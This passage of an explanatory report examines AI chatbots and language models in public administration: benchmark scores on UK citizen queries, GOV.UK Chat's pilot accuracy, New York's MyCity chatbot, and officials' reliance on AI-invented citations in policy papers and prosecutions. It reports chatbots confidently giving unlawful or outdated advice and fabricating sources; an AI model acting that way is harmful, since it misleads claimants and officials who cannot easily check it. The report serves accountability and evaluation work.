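| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
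| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The standard deviations matter more to a claimant than the small differences between the means. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's replies scored 0.96 or more, but its mean was only 0.81. If 85% of its replies had scored 0.95 and the other 15% had scored zero, the mean and standard deviation would be almost the same as the real ones. The true pattern is surely messier, but a minority of very bad replies must be pulling the mean down. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower median but a much smaller spread, so it probably gave very bad replies less often, which would make it the better choice for an enquiry desk.

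The models hardly ever abstained. The program that looked for abstentions wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, so most of the abstention rates in the table are indistinguishable from zero. A perfect model would never need to abstain, because gov.uk contains an answer to every question in the set, but these models also answered the questions on which they did badly. The Open Data Institute concludes that for such questions "no advice is better than bad advice".

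Asking for shorter answers did not reliably help. When the researchers showed the models three example answers, six became less verbose, but five of those six also scored lower, mostly by small amounts.

Haiku's score of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of what it wrote was right. The expected answers average 499 characters, or roughly 80 words, and Haiku's replies made 16.6 more claims than those answers contained. If each expected fact could support only one claim, a score of 0.87 would require about 57 facts in those 80 words, so the grader must often have credited several claims to the same fact. In the other direction, a true claim counts as unsupported if the expected answer leaves it out, which lowers the score.

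People checked only 100 of the question-answer pairs. The researchers tested most models on 7,355 questions but the four ChatGPT models on only 500, and newer models have since replaced several of the 11 models tested. The expected answers also go out of date. Once gov.uk changes a benefit rate, a model loses marks for giving the new rate instead of the old one. Majithia and colleagues plan regular updates for this reason.

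Newer evidence suggests that chatbots struggle with rules that change. The fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and had people mark the answers. Many were accurate, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules as current. Several also gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

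### Few benchmarks fit public-sector work

CitizenQuery-UK tests models on one question at a time. Some public bodies also want agents that can, for example, collect the documents for a case, check them and draft a letter. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues looked for tests that would help an office choose such a system. They wanted a benchmark to use realistic public-sector tasks, linked so that a mistake in one step affects the next. They also wanted it to report what the system costs to run and whether it works equally well for different groups of people.

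They collected more than 1,300 papers and had a language model sort them, after refining its instructions against 54 papers they had labelled by hand. The model identified 518 benchmarks for agents. Of these, 308 were realistic, 94 of those also had linked steps, and eight of the 94 concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness. Their subjects included courts, climate finance and logistics, but not advice on benefits or tax.

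The counts are rough. The model found linked steps three times as often as the researchers did in the papers used to check it. It also applied a stricter definition of public-sector work, so the true number may be higher than eight. The finding that no benchmark meets every criterion is more reliable, because only 1.9% of the 518 reported anything on fairness and only one reported both fairness and cost.

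An office that wants a simple enquiry chatbot does not need linked steps, but it needs to know whether some groups get worse answers. CitizenQuery-UK could help show this because each question comes with a fictional person's age, education and region. However, Majithia and colleagues have so far broken down their results only by model.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using official guidance that it retrieves. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, began developing it with a prototype in 2023. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service acknowledged that the answers were less accurate than GOV.UK requires. Testers also saw a few hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

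Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two larger pilots that followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the iPhone app. The developers report that accuracy has risen from 76% at their "earliest benchmark" to 90%, and that the chatbot now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

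The 10% of answers rated inaccurate should not be read as a hallucination rate, because many of them cover some parts of the question and not others. Assessors, who include subject experts and automated tools, rate an answer accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells a claimant that she has 30 days to appeal, but omits that she must first ask the office to reconsider. That answer would fail, and it should, because the omission could lose her the appeal just as a wrong deadline could. Still, an office would want to know how many of the failures were omissions and how many were false statements. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists accuracy and completeness as separate criteria, so the team has the means to distinguish them.

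The rise from 76% to 90% probably reflects a real improvement, but the pilots can't show how large it was. The web users and iPhone testers were different people who asked different questions. Staff scored 1,084 question-answer pairs in the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot. The developers also changed the system after the web pilot, for example by letting the chatbot ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. It isn't even clear that the 76% came from the web pilot. Running the old and new versions on the same set of questions would show how much the system improved.

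Users' opinions are a poor substitute for such a test. In the 2023 trial, nearly 70% of the people surveyed found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The latest figures are 73% and 64%, so satisfaction has barely changed while measured accuracy has risen a good deal. These surveys were small. The first had 157 replies, and the latest percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 responses in the app pilot. But other research also suggests that users are bad at spotting errors. Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) found that some users believed the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK.

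The chatbot became available in the ordinary app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched officially on 14 May. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. It also reports the same level of performance as in the recent pilot, but gives no new figures. If all those questions were within scope and the pilot's rates held, the chatbot answered about 13,200 of them and fell short of the standard in about 1,300 cases.

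That number could grow quickly. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May. They have to opt in to use the chatbot, though, and its developers still called it experimental in August. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that new users see three introductory screens, one of which warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the linked guidance.

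### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity portal in autumn 2023. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit news outlets, found it giving advice that would have led people to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. It suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a form of federal rent assistance. It also said businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and it couldn't correctly state the minimum wage.

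City officials had known that errors would be serious. At a panel about the tool, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, alluded to a lawsuit over a wrong answer from an airline's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes the remark and reports that the chatbot was still running after its errors became public.

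Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, promised to fix the chatbot. Administrators improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would answer. They also warned users in a notice not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, although the tool was meant to explain the city's rules.

The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and listed it among possible savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down and replaced it with a message saying the beta test had ended. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* separately found the whole MyCity portal, not just the chatbot, "poorly managed" after $100 million of spending.

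The city has kept other AI tools, including one that matches residents' photographs to the right service request. It has been slower to set up oversight. A law required a new office to assess the algorithms that city agencies use. The office was due to open by June, but in July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it.

Reporters' tests can expose dangerous answers, but they don't measure the error rate. The MyCity chatbot may have answered many routine questions correctly, but an employer who followed its advice on tips would still have broken the law.

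### How accurate is human advice?

A public body considering a chatbot also needs to know how often its staff are wrong. Departments' call centres seem comparable to GOV.UK Chat, since some pilot users said the tool had saved them a call to one. However, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record of how the tool works, states that it had no comparable predecessor. The published pilot results include no score for human advisers.

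The best-known audits of human advice are American and more than 20 years old. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the helpline for Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its staff made 420 calls, asking each of six common questions 70 times. They got an accurate answer on 61% of calls, an inaccurate one on 29% and no answer on 10% (*Accuracy of Responses from the 1-800-MEDICARE Help Line Should Be Improved*, 2004).

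Treasury inspectors tested tax advice in a similar way, posing as taxpayers at Internal Revenue Service (IRS) walk-in centres between July and December 2002. Staff answered 57% of their questions correctly and 28% wrongly. In most of the other cases, staff told the inspectors to look up the answer themselves.

If GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope and 90% of those answers are fully accurate, about 79 of every 100 such questions would get a fully accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The table shows this figure alongside the two audits.

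| Service | Accurate | Inaccurate | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax walk-in centres, 2002 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| Medicare helpline, 2004 | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| GOV.UK Chat, figures from March 2026 | 79% | 9% | 12% |

GOV.UK Chat appears much more accurate than the American systems, and part of the difference is probably real. Its assessors count incomplete answers as inaccurate, which makes an inaccuracy rate of 9% harder to achieve. However, its developers assessed their own product, while outside auditors assessed the American systems. The auditors chose a small set of questions, so a few hard ones could have lowered the scores considerably.

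Another audit from 2004 shows how much the results depend on the questions asked and the standard applied. The Government Accountability Office made 300 calls to the centres that advise doctors and other providers on Medicare's billing rules. Only 4% of the answers were both correct and complete.

Human advisers can also do far better than they did in these audits. By the early 2010s, IRS reviewers who listened to samples of calls rated more than 90% of the answers on tax law as accurate. This is similar to GOV.UK Chat's 90%, and both figures come from the organisation that gave the advice. From 2014 the IRS took only basic tax-law questions by phone, and only during the filing season. This was a kind of abstention, and it makes later scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

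GOV.UK Chat probably gives better answers than two poorly performing American services did two decades ago. Nobody has shown that it does better or worse than a trained British adviser today. Test callers could find out by putting the same questions to the chatbot and to a department's phone line, then having assessors grade the answers without knowing their source. About 640 questions to each would usually be enough to detect a difference between 79% and 85%.

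## What has happened when officials relied on invented text?

Officials also use language models for work the public rarely sees, such as finding sources for a policy paper or precedents for a court case. A false reference in a draft can end up in a government decision. Since 2025, journalists, academics and opposing lawyers have found invented material in immigration policy, health funding rules and prosecution papers. Some cases led to a refund or a suspension. In others, a government withdrew a policy or a court blocked it. A few cases involved decisions about particular people.

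A false reference does not prove that anyone used a model, because people also misremember titles, copy mistakes from other reference lists and mistype case numbers. The table starts with the cases with the strongest evidence of AI use.

| Case | False material | Evidence that a model produced it |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department lawyer | Quotations in a court filing | The department's ethics office found that the lawyer had used AI |
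| West Midlands Police | A football match | The chief constable named Microsoft Copilot as the source |
| Deloitte's report for Australia | Academic references and a court quotation | Deloitte disclosed using GPT-4o, but not that it caused the errors |
| Extradition of two people to Romania | Two court cases | The prosecution service called AI the likely origin |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Academic references | The minister called AI the "most plausible explanation" |
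| South Africa's immigration white paper | References | The department reported "apparent" AI hallucinations |
| Prosecution of a child in England | One court case | A newspaper understood that it came from an AI answer in a web search |
| US teen pregnancy grants | Health studies | A judge inferred it from the pattern of errors |

### Refunds and discipline

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed Australia's system for penalizing jobseekers who miss their obligations, under a government contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited works that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte agreed in October to refund part of its fee, and the corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o. The employment department said the recommendations stood.

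The following month *The Independent*, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations and again stood by its recommendations. The recommendations may well have been sound. But if a report's conclusions stay the same after it loses some of its sources, either other evidence supported the conclusions or they never depended much on those sources, and a minister reading the report can't easily tell which.

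South Africa's Department of Home Affairs had a much larger problem with its Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection, which Cabinet had recently approved. The news site News24 could not trace 102 of the paper's 148 references (69%), according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026). Some of the 102 may be garbled versions of real references rather than inventions, but ordinary carelessness is unlikely to have produced so many.

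News24 alerted the department, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). The department suspended a chief director on 30 April 2026 and announced that it would suspend a director involved in the drafting the following Monday. Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* describes the suspensions as precautionary and says the department appointed two independent law firms. It also describes the references as "appended" to the white paper, which leaves open whether anyone drafting the policy had relied on them or somebody added the list afterwards to make the paper look better researched.

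In a summary released in November 2026, the US Justice Department's ethics office found that one of the department's own lawyers had used AI to draft a court filing with invented quotations and had then misled the court about it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) reports that the office called the violations knowing and intentional. The summary is anonymous, but Bloomberg Law noted that it matched the case of a civil lawyer in North Carolina who had been defending the government and lost his job in March. A judge reprimanded that lawyer for the filing and also for a lack of candour, which can't be blamed on the model.

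### Policies withdrawn or blocked

South Africa's government had withdrawn another policy paper, on artificial intelligence, days before the Home Affairs suspensions. Cabinet approved the Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy on 25 March 2026, and the communications department published it for comment on 10 April. At least 10% of the academic sources in the draft's reference list were fictitious, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April after an internal inquiry confirmed the problem.

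In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the minister, Malatsi, refuses to treat the references as a clerical slip and says that the failure "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". He thought somebody had probably included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to Channel Africa's *SA’s Draft AI Policy withdrawn as fictitious references exposed*. BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* reports that the department later blamed "irresponsible use of AI tools" and suspended officials while it continued to investigate.

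The false references delayed South Africa's AI policy, because a consultation already open for sixteen days had to stop. The policy was still a draft, so they did not bind anyone. The two South African papers also show that the consequence depends little on the number of false references. The government withdrew the AI policy over a tenth of its academic sources, while its immediate response to the white paper, in which more than two-thirds of the references could not be traced by News24, was to discipline officials. The subject may explain part of the difference, since a government can hardly consult the public on the responsible use of AI with a document that appears to have been written using AI irresponsibly.

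The American case went to court. Since 2010, Congress has funded local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. It reserves three-quarters of the grant money for approaches that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and the rest for testing new ones. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new conditions for these grants. One required applicants to teach "body literacy", the department's term for knowing how a healthy body works.

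HHS cited seven articles on body literacy. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and organisations that sued, looked for all seven and could not find five as cited. Two of the five appeared to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles published in different journals.

The real articles, once located, did not support HHS's argument. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that one was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, though HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions. Another reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility, but HHS had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. A program that checked only whether similar titles existed might have passed both citations.

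In *Hennepin County v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia called these faults "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This is a reasonable inference from the pattern, but the court did not establish how the notices were written. The count of five also comes from one side's lawyer. HHS offered little evidence in reply at this early stage and did not answer a request for comment from the *Washington Post*, according to HealthDay (2026).

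Crosscheck argues that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and HHS had none. HHS had acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. If officials asked a model for studies showing that the approach worked, they would have been assuming that such studies exist, when they may not, much as someone who asks why vaccines cause autism wrongly assumes that they do. This would explain the errors, but it is a guess, since nobody outside HHS knows what its staff asked, or whether they asked a model at all.

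Cooper had several objections besides the invented studies, and would probably have blocked the policy even if all seven articles had been genuine but weak. HHS had not defined terms such as "gender ideology", so grant recipients could not tell what the policy prohibited. It had required abstinence teaching in every programme despite evidence that teaching abstinence alone doesn't generally work, and it had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier policy.

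The remedy was also limited. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, stopped HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. The judge did not restore the grants that HHS had already cancelled, worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams, because it was unclear whether that power belonged to a different court.

HHS had faced a similar problem before. In 2025 the *Washington Post* examined the 522 footnotes in the first version of the "MAHA Report", a children's health assessment led by the health secretary, and found that several cited studies did not exist. HealthDay also reports at least 21 dead links, though these are weaker evidence of fabrication than the missing studies because real web pages often disappear.

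### Decisions about particular people

In November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters, after West Midlands Police advised a local safety group that they posed a risk. The force's evidence included trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which had never been played. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying the mistake came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

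The invented match may not have been decisive. The chief inspector of constabulary found other inaccuracies in the police evidence and concluded that the force had looked for support for a ban it already favoured. An official who already favours a decision may be less inclined to check a false statement that supports it. Whether or not the invented match was decisive, the supporters could not attend, and they had no opportunity to correct the evidence before the decision.

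Prosecutors in England have twice put nonexistent cases into papers affecting someone's liberty. The first incident involved Andreea-Maria Tobosaru and Ionut-Andrei Tofan, whom Romania wanted the United Kingdom to extradite to serve short prison sentences. People already convicted can be extradited only if their sentence is at least four months. Tobosaru's sentence for selling fireworks without a licence was exactly four months, but a Romanian court had reached it by merging two sentences of three months. Only part of what she had done would have been a crime in England.

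Her appeal therefore depended on whether a judge should look at the total sentence or at the sentence for each offence. A real decision of the House of Lords, *Pilecki v Poland*, supported using the total. In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) added two more cases, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, to show that courts had continued to follow *Pilecki*. Neither case existed, though both citations had a year and a reference number in the correct format.

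According to the judge's ruling on the appeals, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026), a CPS lawyer reviewed the document without properly checking the two cases. A prosecution barrister repeated them in a second document nine days later. In September, another judge gave permission to appeal with the papers before the court, and nobody identified the error then either. When the prosecution filed its main written argument on 2 February 2026, it left the cases out without explanation. The next day, the defence lawyers told the CPS that they had searched the usual databases and found neither case.

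The CPS apologized and said in March that the citations had probably come from AI. It blamed the reviewing lawyer's failure to check them, which is a fair but incomplete explanation. It also wrongly told the court that the barrister had not noticed the problem until the defence raised it. The barrister had reported it to the CPS shortly before then. The CPS corrected its account in June, after the judge had repeated the error in a draft judgment.

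Managers also reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar errors. This is reassuring about the lawyer but not conclusive, because even if each file had a 3.8% chance of containing an invented case, independently of the others, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding none in 78. The review covered only one lawyer, so it provided very little evidence about the rest of the service. The CPS nevertheless concluded that the risk of recurrence was low.

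Seven weeks after that letter, another CPS prosecutor relied on a nonexistent case when deciding whether to continue prosecuting a boy, now 14, for a serious offence he had allegedly committed at 11. Her written record, dated 21 April 2026, referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a Court of Appeal decision from 2024. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives these dates and reports that the CPS did not disclose the record until 7 October to the boy's lawyers, who found the problem within about a week.

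The prosecutor then said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords case from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she claimed to have taken from it were not in that case and were also wrong in law. The disputed principles matter more than the wrong name, because correcting the name is enough only if a prosecutor has read the case and written down the wrong title. If the principles came from a generated summary, citing a real case just makes them look better supported.

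The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome, for reasons Rose (2026) sets out in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. The boy's barrister accepted that the question was whether the principles were wrong or contrary to CPS guidance, whatever case they were attributed to, and that several were uncontroversial. The judges had already rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others. They dismissed the challenge, so the prosecution could continue.

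The evidence of AI use is weaker here than in the extradition case. The judges did not explain how the citation arose. Bot Mutiny quotes the CPS, which attributed the error to "conducting legal research using the internet", and the *Guardian*, which understood that the search had produced an AI summary containing the false case. If so, the prosecutor may have found the invented precedent through a search engine without ever opening a chatbot.

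None of these three cases shows that invented text changed a decision. In the extradition appeals the real precedent was enough, and the parties had dropped the false ones before the hearing. In the boy's case the court found the law sound without *R v J*. Sweeting still thought the episode serious enough to record, because the same error could have had grave consequences in other circumstances. A defendant without a lawyer might not have known how to search for *Vlad v Romania*, and might have assumed that the cases on the prosecution's list were real.

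### What the cases cannot show

All these cases became public because someone found the errors, usually someone with a reason to be suspicious, access to the document and enough expertise to check it. Opposing lawyers have all three, and journalists often do once a policy is published. An internal briefing on housing benefit may never reach a reader like that. The error in the boy's case went undetected for more than five months while the record stayed inside the CPS, and his lawyers found it only because they received the record.

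The collection also consists mostly of fabricated citations. An invented article or court case is easy to recognize once a reader searches for it. A model can also leave an inconvenient finding out of a summary or state a false figure without a source, and checking the references would reveal neither error. Fabricated citations may therefore make up a much larger share of the known cases than of the errors officials rely on.

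Court counts have similar problems. The barrister Matthew Lee's list of British cases reached 100 in October 2026, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Most of this year's court errors came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The total therefore doesn't measure how often government lawyers make such errors. Lee thinks the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", since many lower courts don't publish their decisions.

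The known errors may be only a small share of the total, but the size of that share is unknown. One hundred known errors would imply about 200 in total if people detect half of them, but about 5,000 if they detect one in fifty. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of documents that officials prepared with AI, including those in which it helped them find a real case they would otherwise have missed. Known errors could rise because models had become less reliable or users less careful, but also because more officials were using AI or more readers were checking.

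A better estimate would need a random sample of government documents, including ones that nobody had complained about. Checkers could look up every reference in these documents, then do the same for documents from before ChatGPT's release to see how many false references officials produced without it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's experiments suggest that AI agents could do the first search. People could then check whatever the agents flagged. This would still miss most errors other than false references, but it would measure how often false references occur, which a list of scandals can't do.

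## Why does a false answer matter more when it comes from a public body?

Someone who believes a wrong deadline from a chatbot may lose money, whether the chatbot belongs to an airline or a benefits office. A company can usually choose to correct its mistake, but a benefits office may have no legal power to do so. Claimants also have no other office to go to, while a dissatisfied airline customer can switch to a rival.

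### The office can't waive the law

A shop can honour a discount that its chatbot offers by mistake, but a public office may act only as the law allows, a principle lawyers call legality. Suppose a statute gives claimants 30 days to appeal and the office's chatbot tells one of them that she has 60. If she appeals on day 45, the office may have no power to accept the appeal. The principle stops officials from changing the law by misdescribing it, but it leaves the person who asked to bear the consequences of the mistake.

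American federal law is especially strict with people who rely on wrong official advice. In the US Supreme Court case *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers applied to a government corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agents that 400 of those acres were reseeded winter-wheat land, and the agents said the whole crop was insurable. After a drought destroyed most of the crop, the corporation refused to pay because regulations published seven weeks before the application excluded reseeded wheat. The court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but ruled against the farmers by five votes to four. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, arguing that farmers could not be expected to keep up with the official register of regulations.

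Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, lost $3,993 in a similar way. He drew a federal disability pension for poor eyesight and drove a school bus. He would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's pay, so in 1986 he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much overtime he could take. The specialist told him the limit mattered only if he reached it two years running, and gave him an official form that said the same. Congress had shortened the period to one year in 1982. Richmond took the overtime and lost six months' pension. A chatbot that retrieves outdated guidance makes the same kind of mistake.

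In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that Charles Richmond could not recover benefits he had lost by relying on wrong official advice, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only if a statute authorizes them. The majority feared that officials who disliked a limit on benefits could defeat it by telling people that it did not apply. They also thought that making the government pay for wrong advice might produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice", which would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that such claims had been possible for almost 30 years without a noticeable drain on public funds. His reply answers the worry about cost well, but it doesn't show whether agencies would give less advice if they regularly lost such cases.

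A legislature can soften the rule. In 1989 Congress did so for people who fail to claim social security benefits in time because the agency misinformed them. The law now treats them as having applied on the day they were misinformed, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. But it covers only misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency, so someone misled by a chatbot might first have to argue that its answer counts.

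### When wrong advice is binding

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

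Moffatt won with a screenshot as evidence, although Richmond had lost with an official form. The Moffatt decision is sensible, but it is a weak precedent for claims against a public body because Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, which a benefits office does not have with a claimant. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* found no other ruling directly on the point and treats the question as open in English law.

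Many countries offer more protection than the United States through the doctrine of legitimate expectations, which can hold a public body to what it has led someone to expect. In 1999, for example, the English Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could stay in a particular home for life. That authority had the power to keep its promise, but the doctrine is weaker when an official has misstated the law. Practical Law's *Taxation and protection for legitimate expectation* (2014) explains that taxpayers can normally expect only that the authorities will tax them according to statute, not according to a wrong view of it.

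HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, accepts that its own wrong advice sometimes binds it. Under HMRC's *Admin Law Manual*, the taxpayer must have made it plain that they wanted fully considered advice, said what they would use it for and supplied all the relevant information. The advice must have been clear and unqualified, and the taxpayer must have relied on it and stand to lose if HMRC applied the correct law. Tax Insider's *When HMRC gives wrong advice* describes a newer, simpler statement of the policy, under which HMRC asks whether it was reasonable to rely on the advice and whether departing from it would be very unfair. Even when a taxpayer succeeds, HMRC says the correct law normally applies from the day they learn of the error.

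A user of GOV.UK Chat would probably struggle to meet the conditions in the manual. A question typed into an app is hardly a request for fully considered advice, and the app warns users to check the linked guidance. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) also states that the tool "does not attempt to provide advice". The consumer organisation Which? warns that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and could face a penalty. Yet LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* points out that the tool is an official government product and can present incorrect answers as fact.

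The warning is honest, but it leaves the risk with the person least able to judge it. Air Canada's link to the correct page did not protect the airline, but a similar link may well protect a government. British departments can make discretionary payments to people harmed by their mistakes, though a misled claimant can't count on getting one.

### Simple answers to complicated law

Official tools were giving wrong answers before language models arrived. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied the automated guidance of US federal agencies and interviewed officials responsible for it. The tools included Emma, which had answered more than 35 million immigration enquiries, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Interactive Tax Assistant, which had over five million visits in 2020. A Notice & Comment review of the researchers' later book makes clear that these tools did not use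 language models. Officials approved every answer in advance, so the tools could not invent one.

They could still mislead people through what Blank and Osofsky call "simplexity", presenting complicated law as if it were simple without changing the law itself. In one of their examples, a car salesman wants to know whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree from his taxable income. The tax assistant asks him set questions and tells him that he can. But the IRS has often challenged such deductions, and courts have ruled both ways. The assistant's answer doesn't bind the IRS if it challenges his deduction, and the assistant is not on the list of sources that a taxpayer can cite to avoid a penalty for negligence.

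In another example, parents ask whether their daughter's swimming scholarship is taxable. She has to compete, so they answer that the scholarship is payment for services, and the assistant tells them it is taxable. It doesn't ask about a condition in a 1977 IRS ruling that might have made the scholarship tax-free. This mistake is less likely to be discovered than the salesman's. The IRS may audit someone who claims too much, but nobody is likely to contact a family that has paid tax it didn't owe. Complaints and audits therefore give an office a distorted picture of its errors, because they rarely reveal the claims it wrongly discouraged.

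Some officials thought their tools could not be wrong. One said that an answer might be a poor match for the question, but that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate". Some also believed users did not rely on the answers, although their agencies were promoting the tools and counted heavy use as a success. Another measure of success was a falling rate of "I don't know" responses, which closely resembles the scoring that rewards language models for guessing.

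Blank and Osofsky recommended that agencies protect people from penalties when they reasonably rely on an automated answer. The government's advisory body on administrative procedure, which had commissioned the research, adopted 20 of their recommendations but not this one, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025). Under this modest reform, the salesman would still have owed the tax, but he would not have been penalized for relying on the IRS's answer.

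### Reasons, equal treatment and choice

Public bodies often have to give reasons for their decisions, so that the person affected can decide whether to appeal and a court can check the decision. A false reason defeats both purposes. If an office tells a claimant that it refused her claim because of a missing payslip, but actually refused it for a different reason, she may spend her appeal looking for the payslip. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its recommendation, so an office that copies the explanation into a decision letter could unknowingly mislead the claimant.

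Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that invented content and uncritical reliance on it weaken the duties of explanation and human oversight in European law. The article is mainly about the legal profession, but the argument fits an office that decides claims. It applies less strongly to an enquiry desk, which only gives information. Some of these duties, such as the data protection rules on automated decisions, also apply to companies, so public and private bodies differ here only in degree.

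An office should also treat like cases alike, and automation can help. Blank and Osofsky count it as an advantage that everyone who asks a common question gets the same response, whereas staff on a phone line might contradict one another. An office loses some of this advantage if its language model gives one claimant a 30-day deadline and another, who worded the question differently, a 60-day one. But consistency isn't enough, because an office can give everybody the same wrong deadline. Wrong answers also harm some people more than others. Blank and Osofsky argue that people without advisers tend to follow official guidance even when it goes against their interests, while people with good lawyers are far less likely to.

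A claimant who distrusts the office's chatbot may be able to ask a charity or a lawyer, but only the office can grant the benefit. Claimants' lack of choice is therefore a stronger reason for the office to take care when making decisions than when giving advice. It also reduces the pressure to improve, since the office doesn't lose claimants by misleading them.

### One mistake in every similar case

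A single model can repeat the same mistake across many cases, while mistakes by many clerks would be scattered. If 1,000 clerks each handle one similar case, with an independent 2% chance of error, about 20 people will get a wrong answer, and nearly always between 7 and 33. If one system handles all 1,000 cases and has a 2% chance of misreading the rule, either nobody will get a wrong answer or all 1,000 people will.

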